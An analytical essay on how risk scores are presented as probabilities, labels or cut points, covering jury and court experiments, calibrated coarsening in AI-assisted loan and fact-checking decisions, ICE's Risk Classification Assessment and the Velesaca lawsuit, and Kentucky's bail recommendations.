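It does not show that the jurors with labels understood the risk. In the same simulation, jurors overestimated risk most when the expert used a higher-risk label, and they treated the four levels as roughly two, "low" and "high". Ashley Batastini and colleagues tested several formats on 155 former jurors, in a study described in Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*. Jurors who heard only that a defendant was "medium risk" severely overestimated how likely he was to be violent. Those who also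 heard a numerical estimate and a plan for managing the risk did not. The format did not affect jurors' sentencing or release decisions.

Lay audiences can find numbers difficult, so they need the probability with some explanation, including how often similar people reoffend. A label beside the number may also help, but an assessor who picks that label is making the value judgment that Scurich wants to leave to the court.

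People who work with risk scores every day seem to cope better, at least some of the time. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, gave 246 judges, prosecutors and other court professionals a short description of a man accused of stealing from a pawn shop. The researchers varied four things:

- whether the results described his chance of success or of failure
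- whether they appeared as a percentage or a frequency, such as 10 percent or 1 in 10
- whether the risk was low or high
- whether he was Black or White

In *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don't Add Up* (Policy Research, 2023), Zottola and Stewart report that neither the framing nor the numerical format affected respondents' recommendations. The level of risk affected recommendations only for the White man. Respondents were more likely to recommend releasing him with conditions when his risk was high, while most recommended conditions for the Black man at either risk level.

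No version of the description contained the words "low risk" or "high risk", so the experiment did not test whether numbers work better than labels. It does show that court professionals can respond to a number, but that giving them one does not ensure they apply it equally.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how much the form of a number matters. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in the hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" similar to him would be violent than when they read "20% likely", as *Communicating Violence Risk* recounts. An assessor can therefore influence a decision without using a label. In *Effects of Presentation of Pretrial Risk Probabilities on Pretrial Release Decisions*, an undergraduate project with 298 court professionals, Rodriguez found no sign that decisions depended on whether the professionals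 saw a single probability or a range from 30 to 50 percent. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Judges and clinicians prefer categories, but that preference alone is a weak argument against reporting probabilities. The officials in the juvenile study may well have been comfortable with "low risk" while disagreeing by 50 points about what it meant. Clinicians who avoid numbers have objected, more convincingly, that an exact percentage suggests a precision the research does not support.

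### When the probability depends on the comparison group

*Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (Helmus, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) combined 23 samples with a total of 8,106 sexual offenders. The two scales ranked people about equally well across the samples, but the rate of reoffending at any given score varied widely. The scores of the pretrial tool in San Francisco had a similar problem.

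The evaluators' workbook gives two sets of figures. A man with a score of 2 has a 4.6 percent chance of a new sexual charge or conviction within five years if he resembles convicted men in general, and an 11.3 percent chance if he resembles men whom officials had already identified as high in risk and need. The most likely explanation is that the second group has more current problems that the scale does not count.

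Around 20 US states have civil commitment laws, which allow them to hold some sexual offenders after their sentences end. In Washington State, the test is whether a new offense is more likely than not. For a man with a score of 7, the projected reoffending rate over 20 years is 40 percent in the general table and 51 percent in the high-risk table, so the expert's choice of table can decide whether he meets the test. Both figures leave out offenses that never lead to a charge, so neither is quite the probability the test calls for. Helmus finds it ironic that a decision to lock someone up indefinitely depends on the least reliable number these scales produce, and advises evaluators to report such probabilities humbly, if at all.

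This is the most damaging reply to Scurich. It shows that a court should not be given a single probability from a published table as though it were a fact about the person. But it doesn't justify labels that people read as likelihoods, because "high risk" depends on the same unstable rates and the reader cannot see how much they vary.

Labels that express only rank avoid the problem because the ranking is stable. Helmus argues that rank is enough for almost all decisions about sexual offenders, such as who should get treatment first. If a program has room for the riskiest tenth, it can define its top tier as the highest tenth of scores, and a probability would add little.

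A commitment court cannot avoid the question of likelihood in this way, and Scurich's position is strongest there. The expert would have to give the court both figures for the man with a score of 7 and explain which group the man more closely resembles.

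## The case for choosing cut points to improve the decision

Critics of labels assume that people decide better when they see more of the score. Extra detail never hurts a perfect reasoner. Someone who learns that an applicant has a 63 percent chance of repaying a loan can still make the same decision they would have made on hearing "above 50 percent", and may be able to make a better one. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove in *Calibrated Coarsening* that the designer of an AI system should show the whole score if the decision-maker combines evidence by Bayes' rule.

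Yet some people give the score the wrong weight, so they decide better when they see less. On this view, an agency should put its cut points wherever they bring people's decisions closest to those a perfect reasoner would make.

### How hiding a score can remove an error

Someone who gives a score too much or too little weight still makes the right decision for most scores but the wrong one over some intermediate range. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose "calibrated coarsening," which merges the scores in that range with neighboring scores at which the person would decide correctly.

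Suppose a loan officer reads an application and estimates a 40 percent chance of repayment. The AI model's score is its own estimate of that chance and already uses everything in the application. The bank considers a bad loan and a lost good loan equally costly, so the officer should approve whenever the score is above 50. Instead, the officer averages the two estimates. A score of 55 then gives 47.5 percent, and the officer denies the loan. The average exceeds 50 only when the score is above 60, so the officer wrongly denies the loan whenever the score is between 50 and 60.

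Now suppose the officer sees only whether the score is above 50. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, those above 50 average 75. Averaging 75 with 40 gives 57.5, so the officer approves. Scores below 50 average 25, and averaging 25 with 40 gives 32.5, so the officer denies. The officer now makes the best decision at every score, because an applicant at 55 benefits from being grouped with applicants at 95.

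The table extends the example to officers who start from lower estimates. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy each one loses compared with following the score.

| Officer's own estimate | Sees full score | Cut point at 30 | Cut point at 50 | Cut point at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 30% | 4 | 25 | 0 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 25 | 25 | 4 |

A cut point at 50 works perfectly for the first two officers and very badly for the third. The third officer starts from 20 percent and needs stronger evidence than "above 50", so this officer denies everyone, including applicants at 95 who would have gotten loans if the officer had seen the full score. "Above 70" is strong enough to change this officer's mind.

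Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own estimate in each case, some single cut point always beats the full score for an officer who gives the score the wrong weight. Designers rarely know that estimate, and without it, two tiers may do better or worse than the full score, depending on how many officers resemble the first two and how many the third.

### The AI-only boundary

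Dreyfuss and Hoong still recommend placing a single cut point roughly at the AI-only boundary, the score at which someone who knew only the score would switch from denying to approving. For a calibrated score, this is the standard cut point based on how bad each type of error is, which is 50 percent when both are equally bad.

Moving a cut point has two effects. If a bank raises it from 50 to 55, applicants between 50 and 55 get a "no" instead of a "yes". Both messages also change in meaning. "Above 55" is better news than "above 50", so more officers will act on a "yes", while "below 55" is milder than "below 50", so fewer will act on a "no". The AI-only boundary is the best place for the line if only the change in recommendations matters. It is therefore close to the best single cut point when two conditions hold:

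- A small shift in the line hardly changes which officers follow the message.
- The cases in which officers follow the message are typical, so that approving a loan at the boundary is worth about as much in those cases as in all cases.

Dreyfuss and Hoong expect both conditions to hold in many workplaces. Few people would treat a cut point of 52 differently from one of 50. The officers who ignore the message tend to have very strong views in one direction or the other, and these views roughly balance out. The second condition always holds when officers know nothing useful beyond the score. But a bank whose officers nearly all started from 20 percent would need a higher cut point, as the table shows.

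### What loan specialists did with five kinds of advice

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea in late 2024 on American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, 149 of whom finished. The specialists read shortened versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records showed which borrowers had repaid on time. Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct one. The AI model had all the information the specialists had, and their own reading of an application added nothing to its prediction.

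| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's full probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The cut point at 50 percent, the AI-only boundary, beat the full probability by 4 points and no AI by 6. The 4-point advantage shrinks to about 3 after adjustment for differences between the applications. Specialists also decided about 7 percent faster with it than with the full probability, saving roughly three seconds per application.

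With the other two cut points, specialists were about as accurate as they were without any AI. With the cut point at 70 percent, they did barely better than if they had approved every application, which would have been right 66 percent of the time. The model and the specialists were the same in all three versions, so a badly placed cut point was enough to remove the model's benefit.

The specialists mostly went wrong by relying too heavily on their own judgment. With the cut point at 50 percent, they typically followed the message when their own estimate was between 40 and 90 percent and overrode it outside that range. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom they would otherwise have turned down.

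Professional experience did not help specialists find the right cut point. When asked to set it, many chose a point above 50 percent, perhaps because lenders learn to look for clearly good applicants. Given a choice of advice, 69 specialists wanted the full probability, 45 a two-way signal and 35 no AI. About half of those who had done best with a two-way signal still chose the probability. An agency that lets its staff design the categories could easily get worse ones.

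Dreyfuss and Hoong also estimated which cut point would suit each specialist. Under their model, 55 percent of specialists would stay at the 50 percent line, 30 percent would move to the 70 percent line and 15 percent to the 30 percent line, with a predicted further gain of 2.5 points. These predictions are based on past decisions, and the experiment did not test them. Personal cut points would also undermine one of the main arguments for standard tiers, since one officer could see a "yes" and another a "no" for the same applicant.

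### Measuring how people respond to each probability

An agency could set a single cut point, but it could also use three tiers, show the exact probability, hide the AI's prediction or let the AI decide some cases alone. Testing every combination would take too long. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring one curve and calculating the best design from it.

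The curve is *V*(*x*), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they learn that the AI puts the probability of "yes" at *x*. Agarwal and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, it contains everything the designer needs to know about people's behavior. The AI's probabilities must also be calibrated.

To decide which cases to automate, the designer compares *V*(*x*) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw a probability of 50 percent were right 62 percent of the time. Following the AI would have given the right answer only half the time, so those cases should go to people. When people saw a probability of 81 percent, they were right about 79 percent of the time and the AI was right 81 percent of the time, so the AI should decide those cases.

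The curve's shape determines how much to show people in the remaining cases. If it is bowl-shaped, people do best when they see the exact probability. Suppose half the cases have a probability of 24 percent and half have a probability of 81 percent. On the fact-checking curve, people are 73 percent accurate in the lower group and 79 percent accurate in the higher one, for an average of 76 percent. If they saw only the average probability of 52.5 percent, their accuracy would fall to about 63 percent. Where the curve is dome-shaped, merging cases improves decisions. The curve can take this shape if people sharply reduce their effort when the AI reports high confidence, or if they discount its most extreme predictions.

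To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The curve was roughly bowl-shaped. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and better in between. The researchers used the curve to predict the accuracy of several designs, then tested them on another 2,000 people.

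| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three tiers | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

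The AI alone was right 73.3 percent of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was therefore more accurate than leaving them all to either one, but showing people the probability in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

Three tiers worked as well as the exact probability, which favors standard tiers. Unlike in the loan experiment, coarsening neither helped nor hurt. The tiers ran from 0 to 40 percent, 40 to 68 percent and 68 to 100 percent, and participants saw the average probability of each tier (24, 57 or 81 percent), with no color or name. The loan specialists also saw plain statements about a score. Both experiments therefore provide evidence about cut points, but they don't show what would happen if the same tiers had labels such as "high risk".

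The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own judgment. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the fact-checkers' distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The fact-checkers also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 percent, but this reduced effort lowered their accuracy only slightly.

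The curve describes the people, so the boundaries of 33 and 69 percent should stay the same when the agency buys a better model, but the number of cases between them will change. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, which was right 86.4 percent of the time with web access. The share of cases that should go to people fell from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the predicted advantage over leaving everything to the AI fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. The new figures come from the old curve, so they assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

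The method also assumes that only the probability matters, regardless of how the designer arrived at it. This can fail when people and the AI rely on the same information. Suppose a person's private evidence always matches the AI's. If the AI reports exactly 50 percent, the person's own estimate is also 50 percent, and they can only guess. If the person hears only that the AI is certain, but not which way, the average probability is still 50 percent, but they can now tell the answer from their own evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong object to the assumption for this reason, since their specialists and their AI used the same applications. The problem was small in the fact-checking experiment, where people without the AI's probability did 1.6 points better than the curve predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for them.

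### When a calibrated score still misleads

In an earlier theoretical paper, *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider someone who forms a view before seeing the AI's. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act when the AI's confidence rises and everything else stays the same. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated confidence score.

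The following invented figures show how this can happen. A doctor is either doubtful or confident that a treatment will work, and the AI estimates the chance that it will work at either 60 or 80 percent. All four combinations are equally common.

| Doctor's own view | Treatment works when AI gives 60% | Treatment works when AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | 90% |
| Confident | 80% | 70% |
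| **Average** | **60%** | **80%** |

The score is calibrated, as the averages show, and the doctor's confidence is informative. But suppose treatment is worthwhile only above a 75 percent chance of success. A confident doctor should then treat a patient with a score of 60 but not one with a score of 80. A sensible doctor would not guess this rule, and no single cut point on the AI's score would produce it.

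Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the true chance of success never falls when the AI's score and the person's confidence both rise or stay the same. With such a score, a person who trusts higher scores more can reach the best decisions. One way to achieve this alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, a confident doctor would see 80 and 70 percent instead of 60 and 80. This adds a step, because the doctor has to give a view before the system can show its score.

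Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for this problem in 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognized cities or guessed incomes with help from an AI. Only the city task came close to alignment, and it was the only one in which people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone. This is weak evidence that alignment improved their performance, because the four tasks differ in many other ways. The researchers also advise caution, because no participant did the same task with both an aligned and a misaligned score.

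Coarsening a score can compensate when people give it too little weight, but it would not help the confident doctor, whose problem is how the score relates to what the doctor already believes. If people are ignoring a score, the agency therefore needs to find out why before it redraws the tiers.

### Which results survive outside the loan experiment

The loan experiment was an unusually favorable setting for a two-way signal. The specialists knew nothing useful beyond the AI's score, both kinds of error carried the same penalty, and no applicant gained or lost a loan.

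People who have useful information of their own may need the detail that a tier leaves out. Suppose a judge learns a fact that triples the odds that a defendant will come to court. That raises a 30 percent chance to 56 percent, but a 10 percent chance only to 25 percent. A judge who sees only a "below 50 percent" tier can't tell whether the new fact should change the decision.

The AI-only boundary may still be the best place for a single line in such a case, if Dreyfuss and Hoong's two conditions hold. But their experiment gives no reason to expect a single line to work better than showing the full probability. They are running further experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview. For now the fact-checking study is the better guide, because its participants did add information, and it found no benefit from hiding the probability.

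The best design also depends on the designer's goal. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a two-way signal like the one in the loan experiment would be best for getting their fact-checkers to follow the AI, while showing the probability would be best for accuracy. In the loan experiment these goals coincided, because specialists had no good reason to depart from the score. In a courtroom they can conflict, because a scheme that reduces overrides may also remove useful ones.

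Where people have nothing to add, it is fair to ask why they are deciding at all. Following the AI every time would have given the right decision on 82 percent of the loan applications, while specialists reached only 74 percent, even with the best cut point. Dreyfuss and Hoong answer that law and liability often require a human decision, and that lenders must be able to defend their decisions to regulators. That is a good practical reason to design the signal well, but a weaker reason to treat the specialist's signature as an independent check.

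When one kind of error is worse than the other, the same reasoning gives a different cut point. The 70 percent cut point, which did worst in the experiment, would be the AI-only boundary for a bank that loses $7 on each bad loan for every $3 it earns on a good one. An agency should therefore copy the method rather than the 50 percent figure. Neither experiment tested its main designs with one error worse than the other, and real decision-makers may weigh the errors differently from their agency. The specialists mostly approved a loan when they thought repayment more likely than not, as their bonuses encouraged. A judge who expects public blame for a wrongful release, but none for a needless detention, might not adopt the agency's weighting so readily.

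Under both methods, harm to other people counts only if the designer chooses to include it and can measure it. An average can also look good when the errors fall mostly on one group. A two-category signal hides close calls from the people affected, who might want to challenge them.

Measurement is probably the biggest obstacle. The fact-checking study had a database of correct answers, and the loan study used only applicants who had received loans, so their repayment was on record. Courts have no such record for the defendants they jail, so they can't calculate how often their judges were right at each score. They could instead assign cases at random to different category schemes and compare new arrests and days in jail under each. Someone would then have to decide how many extra days in jail are justified to prevent one arrest.

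## The case for treating the category scheme as policy

Legal scholars and civil-liberties groups object when an agency builds value judgments about detention into its software. They argue that officials are making law when they choose which categories a system can output and what follows from each one. In their view, officials should have legal authority for that choice, announce it, and give the people it affects a way to contest it.

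Much of the evidence for this view comes from the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced nationwide in January 2013 to help decide whom to hold while a deportation case is pending. The tool could originally make four recommendations. ICE later removed two of them, bond and release, without a public announcement.

### Two ratings and four recommendations

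When the law does not require detention, ICE may hold a person, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without bond. Federal regulations call for a case-by-case decision. The person has to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will probably come to their hearings.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how the RCA feeds into that decision. It combines an interview with criminal and immigration records, in four sections:

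- **Special vulnerability**, such as serious illness, pregnancy or past torture.
- **Mandatory detention**, which covers people whom the law requires ICE to hold, for example because of certain convictions.
- **Public safety**, a score based on the number, severity and dates of a person's offenses.
- **Flight risk**, a score that at first drew on family ties, length of residence, a stable address and whether the person had a lawyer.

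The software turns the last two scores into separate ratings of low, medium or high, then combines the ratings into one recommendation. At first, it recommended release when both ratings were low and sent many combinations with a medium rating to a supervisor. The officer either agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

The vulnerability section offered little protection. Koulish and Evans (2021) report in *Punishing with Impunity* that officers flagged only 6 percent of people as vulnerable, and that ICE still detained the great majority of them.

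| Possible recommendation | 2013 | From February 2015 | From June 5, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Yes | Only with two low ratings | No |
| Detain, with a bond amount | Yes | No | No |
| Refer to a supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, but two-thirds less often |
| Detain without bond | Yes | Yes | Yes, in more than nine cases in ten |

### Bond goes first

ICE removed the bond option under President Obama, soon after his administration told it to concentrate on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. The same update changed how the ratings worked. Date of entry became the main factor in flight risk, and people who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014 could no longer be recommended for release. Drug possession, previously a low-severity offense, now produced a medium public-safety rating and a recommendation of detention without bond.

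In the New York City area, ICE detained without bond 60 percent of people legally eligible for release in 2014 and 92 percent in 2015. The figure reached 98 percent in 2018, so most of the increase came two years before the change that later led to a lawsuit. Some of that increase may reflect whom ICE was arresting, because the new priorities took effect at about the same time and the number of eligible people in the data fell by half.

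That explanation works less well for people with two low ratings. ICE detained 35 percent of them without bond in 2014, about two-thirds after the February 2015 update and nearly all by 2018. The update made two low ratings harder to get, so the people who still got them should, if anything, have posed less risk than those who got them before.

Courts allow the government to detain immigrants in civil cases mainly to make sure they appear and to protect the public. Evans and Koulish argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that the RCA lost its constitutional basis once enforcement priorities determined the ratings. Their point about the entry date is strong. A recent arrival may well be more likely to abscond, but the rule also applied to recent arrivals with close family and a fixed address. An officer who saw "high flight risk" would take it as a prediction about the person, although it partly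 reflected whom the administration wanted to deport.

### What officers did after release disappeared

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimates the effect of the second removal by comparing decisions made just before and just after June 5, 2017. This design, called a regression discontinuity in time, assumes that nothing else affecting release changed abruptly on that date. President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement and the memoranda implementing it came out in January and February, so they might explain a gradual decline but not a sudden drop in June.

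Releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10 percent of all decisions to about 5 percent. The software now recommended detention for people it would have recommended releasing a week earlier. If officers had been judging each person independently and using the software as a second opinion, they should have started overriding it far more often. But officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

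Even before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman knows of no criminal bail system in which judges follow detention recommendations so consistently. One likely reason is that ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. The drop in releases does, however, fit Albright's finding that bail judges in Kentucky responded strongly to changed recommendations.

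When ICE deleted the release output, it also changed the flight-risk ratings, and Hausman cannot separate the two effects. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the new version rated longstanding residents as high risks. Some officers may have detained people because of the new ratings, and would have done so even if release had remained available. This weakens the claim that deleting one output cut releases in half. It has much less effect on the claim that ICE made policy through its software, because both changes were to the category scheme.

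### How officers' disagreement fed back into the tool

Officers followed the RCA but also influenced what it recommended. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analyzed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. It measured "dissent", an objection to the tool recorded by an officer or supervisor.

| Version | Dissent when the public-safety rating was low | Dissent when it was high |
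|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 33% | 18% |
| 6.3, in use before the 2016 election | 20% | 2% |

Koulish and Calvo call the gap between the two columns "punitive bias". That name is too strong, because an officer may know something about a supposedly low-risk person that the software does not. But such knowledge can't easily explain the rise in dissent after the ICE officers' union endorsed Trump in September 2016. Officers dissented in 26 percent of low-risk cases over the 44 days studied, but in 44 percent on the day after the endorsement and 53 percent on the day after that. Two days is a small sample, but the people under arrest are unlikely to have changed so much overnight.

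Dissent fell between the two versions partly because ICE kept editing the algorithm to reduce it. Evans and Koulish found that the agency changed the points for certain offenses, the cut points between ratings and the recommendations attached to combinations of ratings. Some characteristics that had counted as low risk became medium risk. ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, so frequent overrides of lenient recommendations were a reason to make the tool harsher. This is a poor way to test a tool meant to restrain staff, because the override rate can fall when the tool is changed to match officers' preferences as well as when its predictions improve.

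The New York data suggest that something similar happened in 2017. The share of recommendations that supervisors overrode for people with a low public-safety rating rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May. It dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides contributed to that change. The timing fits, but a new administration that wanted more detention could have caused both the overrides and the change. The 1.4 million assessments can't settle the question because they end in October 2016.

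### The lawsuit in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained the New York data after suing ICE under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2020 it joined The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organization, in a class action against ICE's New York field office.

One plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui Navarro, was a Peruvian living in New York with his wife and daughters. He had overstayed a visa and faced a charge of petty larceny. ICE arrested him on February 18, 2020 and refused to set bond. He first appeared before an immigration judge two weeks later and had until April 9 to consult a lawyer and prepare a bond application. The complaint alleged that immigration judges grant bond to about 40 percent of ICE detainees who get a full hearing. If so, many people spent weeks in jail waiting for a release that ICE could have granted on the first day.

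Jose Velesaca, the lead plaintiff, was a less sympathetic example. He had pleaded guilty to drunk driving twice, and an immigration judge who reviewed his case individually also denied him bond.

ICE replied that it had no policy of refusing release. Its lawyers argued that a supervisor makes the final decision after using the tool, and that staff had been departing from the tool's recommendations more often. A local ICE official said that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges.

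In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein found these answers unpersuasive. Hausman, then a doctoral student acting as an expert for the plaintiffs, had counted the office's decisions. From January 2013 to June 5, 2017, it released 16 percent of people and set a bond for another 13 percent. From then until September 2019, it released under 2 percent and set a bond in only four of about 6,900 cases. Of the 322 people with two low ratings in the later period, it detained 310 without bond. The fact that supervisors had the final say could not explain why they had almost stopped releasing anyone, and ICE had not shown that the people it arrested had suddenly become more dangerous.

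The comparison treats all the years before June 2017 as one period, which makes the 2017 break look sharper than it was. Hellerstein thought it unnecessary to establish exactly when the change happened between 2015 and 2017, because a large change had plainly occurred.

His opinion also bears on whether an "advisory" recommendation is really advisory. Courts can infer a binding policy from what an agency does, even if the agency denies having one. In one of the cases he cites, the Federal Communications Commission had used a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. By that standard, an agency can't defend a response rule just by showing that an official could have overridden it.

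Federal agencies may change their policies, but they must acknowledge and explain the change, follow their own regulations, and seek public comment before issuing a rule with new legal effects. Judge Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed and barred the New York office from applying stricter standards than it had used before June 6, 2017. His ruling was preliminary and concerned the practice of refusing release. He did not decide whether editing the software would by itself require public notice. The order also did little about the removal of bond, which had happened two years before the cutoff date.

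The plaintiffs soon accused ICE of continuing to use the altered tool. The two sides settled in March 2022, though ICE still disputed the allegations, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). ICE agreed to consider release in every case, take disabilities into account and record its reasoning, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022).

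Very little changed. From March 2022 to February 2025 the office released people in 0.8 percent of cases and set a bond in 0.4 percent, Newsday reported. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that time, so neither a new administration nor a binding settlement restored the earlier practice. On August 7, 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE had breached the settlement. He ordered it to write a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day of noncompliance, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. One of those lawyers, Anne Venhuizen, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear".

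The figures behind the 2025 ruling are release rates. They can't show which recommendations the tool now offers or how much officers still rely on it.

### Objecting to the policy and objecting to the software

Defenders of the 2017 change can fairly say that elected governments are entitled to change policy. Voters had chosen a president who promised stricter immigration enforcement, and officers who kept applying his predecessor's preferences would have frustrated that choice. Hausman's recommendation is compatible with this, since he suggests only that a policy change made through an algorithm should be as transparent as any other.

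But the election didn't repeal the regulation, which required individual decisions. ICE never argued in court that a no-release policy would comply with it. The government could have proposed a new regulation and defended it in public. The Supreme Court has allowed immigration officials to use "reasonable presumptions and generic rules" in some settings, so a more categorical approach to detention might have survived.

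Much of the anger about the RCA is about detention itself. A published memo requiring officers to hold everyone would have kept Uzategui in jail just as long, and people who think ICE should release low-risk immigrants would have opposed it just as strongly. Anyone who objects on principle to making policy through hidden software changes should also object to a secret edit that gets more people released. Koulish and Calvo describe the original RCA as a "nudge" that the Obama administration designed to make officers less punitive.

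It is unclear whether software changes behavior more than a memo would. Hausman compares decisions before and after an edit but has no group of officers who received the same policy in writing, so ICE officers might have followed a memo just as closely. He also cites Mummolo's finding that New York police made fewer street stops after the department required more paperwork for each one, which suggests that ordinary management methods can be powerful too.

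The stronger complaint is that software can disguise an instruction as an assessment. Officers would have recognized a memo ordering everyone detained as an order, and lawyers could have challenged it in court. But a recommendation to detain, displayed with two risk ratings, looks like a conclusion about one person. Researchers and civil-liberties lawyers had to bring two freedom-of-information lawsuits to find out how the tool worked and how ICE had used it. *Manipulating Risk* proposes that immigration judges, advocates and detained people be able to review and challenge the assessments, and that ICE check the tool's logic against outcomes.

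The tool had 19 versions in about four years, so requiring public comment on every edit would delay corrections as well as policy changes. Removing "release" was clearly a policy change, because afterward the tool could not recommend letting anyone go, whatever the facts about them. Raising drug possession from low to medium severity is harder to classify. The edit was a correction if ICE had evidence that people with drug convictions committed more crimes after release, but a policy choice if ICE wanted fewer overrides. Outsiders can't tell which unless the agency publishes its reasons and evidence.

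## Do risk labels change what bail judges decide?

Risk labels and recommendations change some bail decisions, but they seem to have much less effect on how many people leave jail. A bail judge is free to disagree with the software, whereas an immigration officer who rejects its recommendation may have to persuade a supervisor. The category scheme therefore matters in bail only to the extent that judges follow the labels. If they always did, whoever set the cut points would also decide who goes to jail.

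### Kentucky's points and the 2011 law

The most useful evidence comes from Kentucky, which in 2011 gave judges a recommendation without changing the existing risk tool. After an arrest, a pretrial officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant and added up the points.

| Points | Label | Recommendation before June 8, 2011 | Recommendation afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | None | No money bail |
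| 6–13 | Moderate | None | No money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None | None |

A hypothetical defendant with another case pending (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13 and is rated a moderate risk. If he also can't show that he has a job or other means of support, he gets one more point and is rated a high risk.

The officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the arrest. The judge could hear the risk label but not the points behind it, and usually decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. After June 2011, a judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

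The new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90 percent of the total. Judges had been allowing such release in only about a third of cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, whereas the legislature set the cutoff at 14.

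### Separating the recommendation from the label

Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to estimate the recommendation's effect. The first design, called differences-in-differences, compares the change in outcomes for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got a new recommendation in June 2011, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. Anything else that made judges more lenient that summer should have helped both groups, so the extra change in the first group is the estimated effect of the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail started at 31 percent and rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share of high-risk defendants, a relative increase of roughly 50 percent.

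The same law required police to issue citations for many misdemeanors instead of making arrests, which could have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright therefore left those offenses out.

The second design compares only defendants near a cutoff. Those with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after June 2011 only those with 13 had a recommendation in their favor. A simple comparison would mislead because the two groups also had different labels, and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap at the cutoff in each period and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. The table also shows the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

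| Advantage of being just below the line, in percentage points | Moderate/high line | Low/moderate line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| After the law | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Difference | 6.2 | 2.0 |

At the line between moderate and high risk, the difference is 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40 percent.

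Both results are upper bounds on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk label, which had been optional before. Some judges may have been hearing the label for the first time, and that alone could have changed their decisions.

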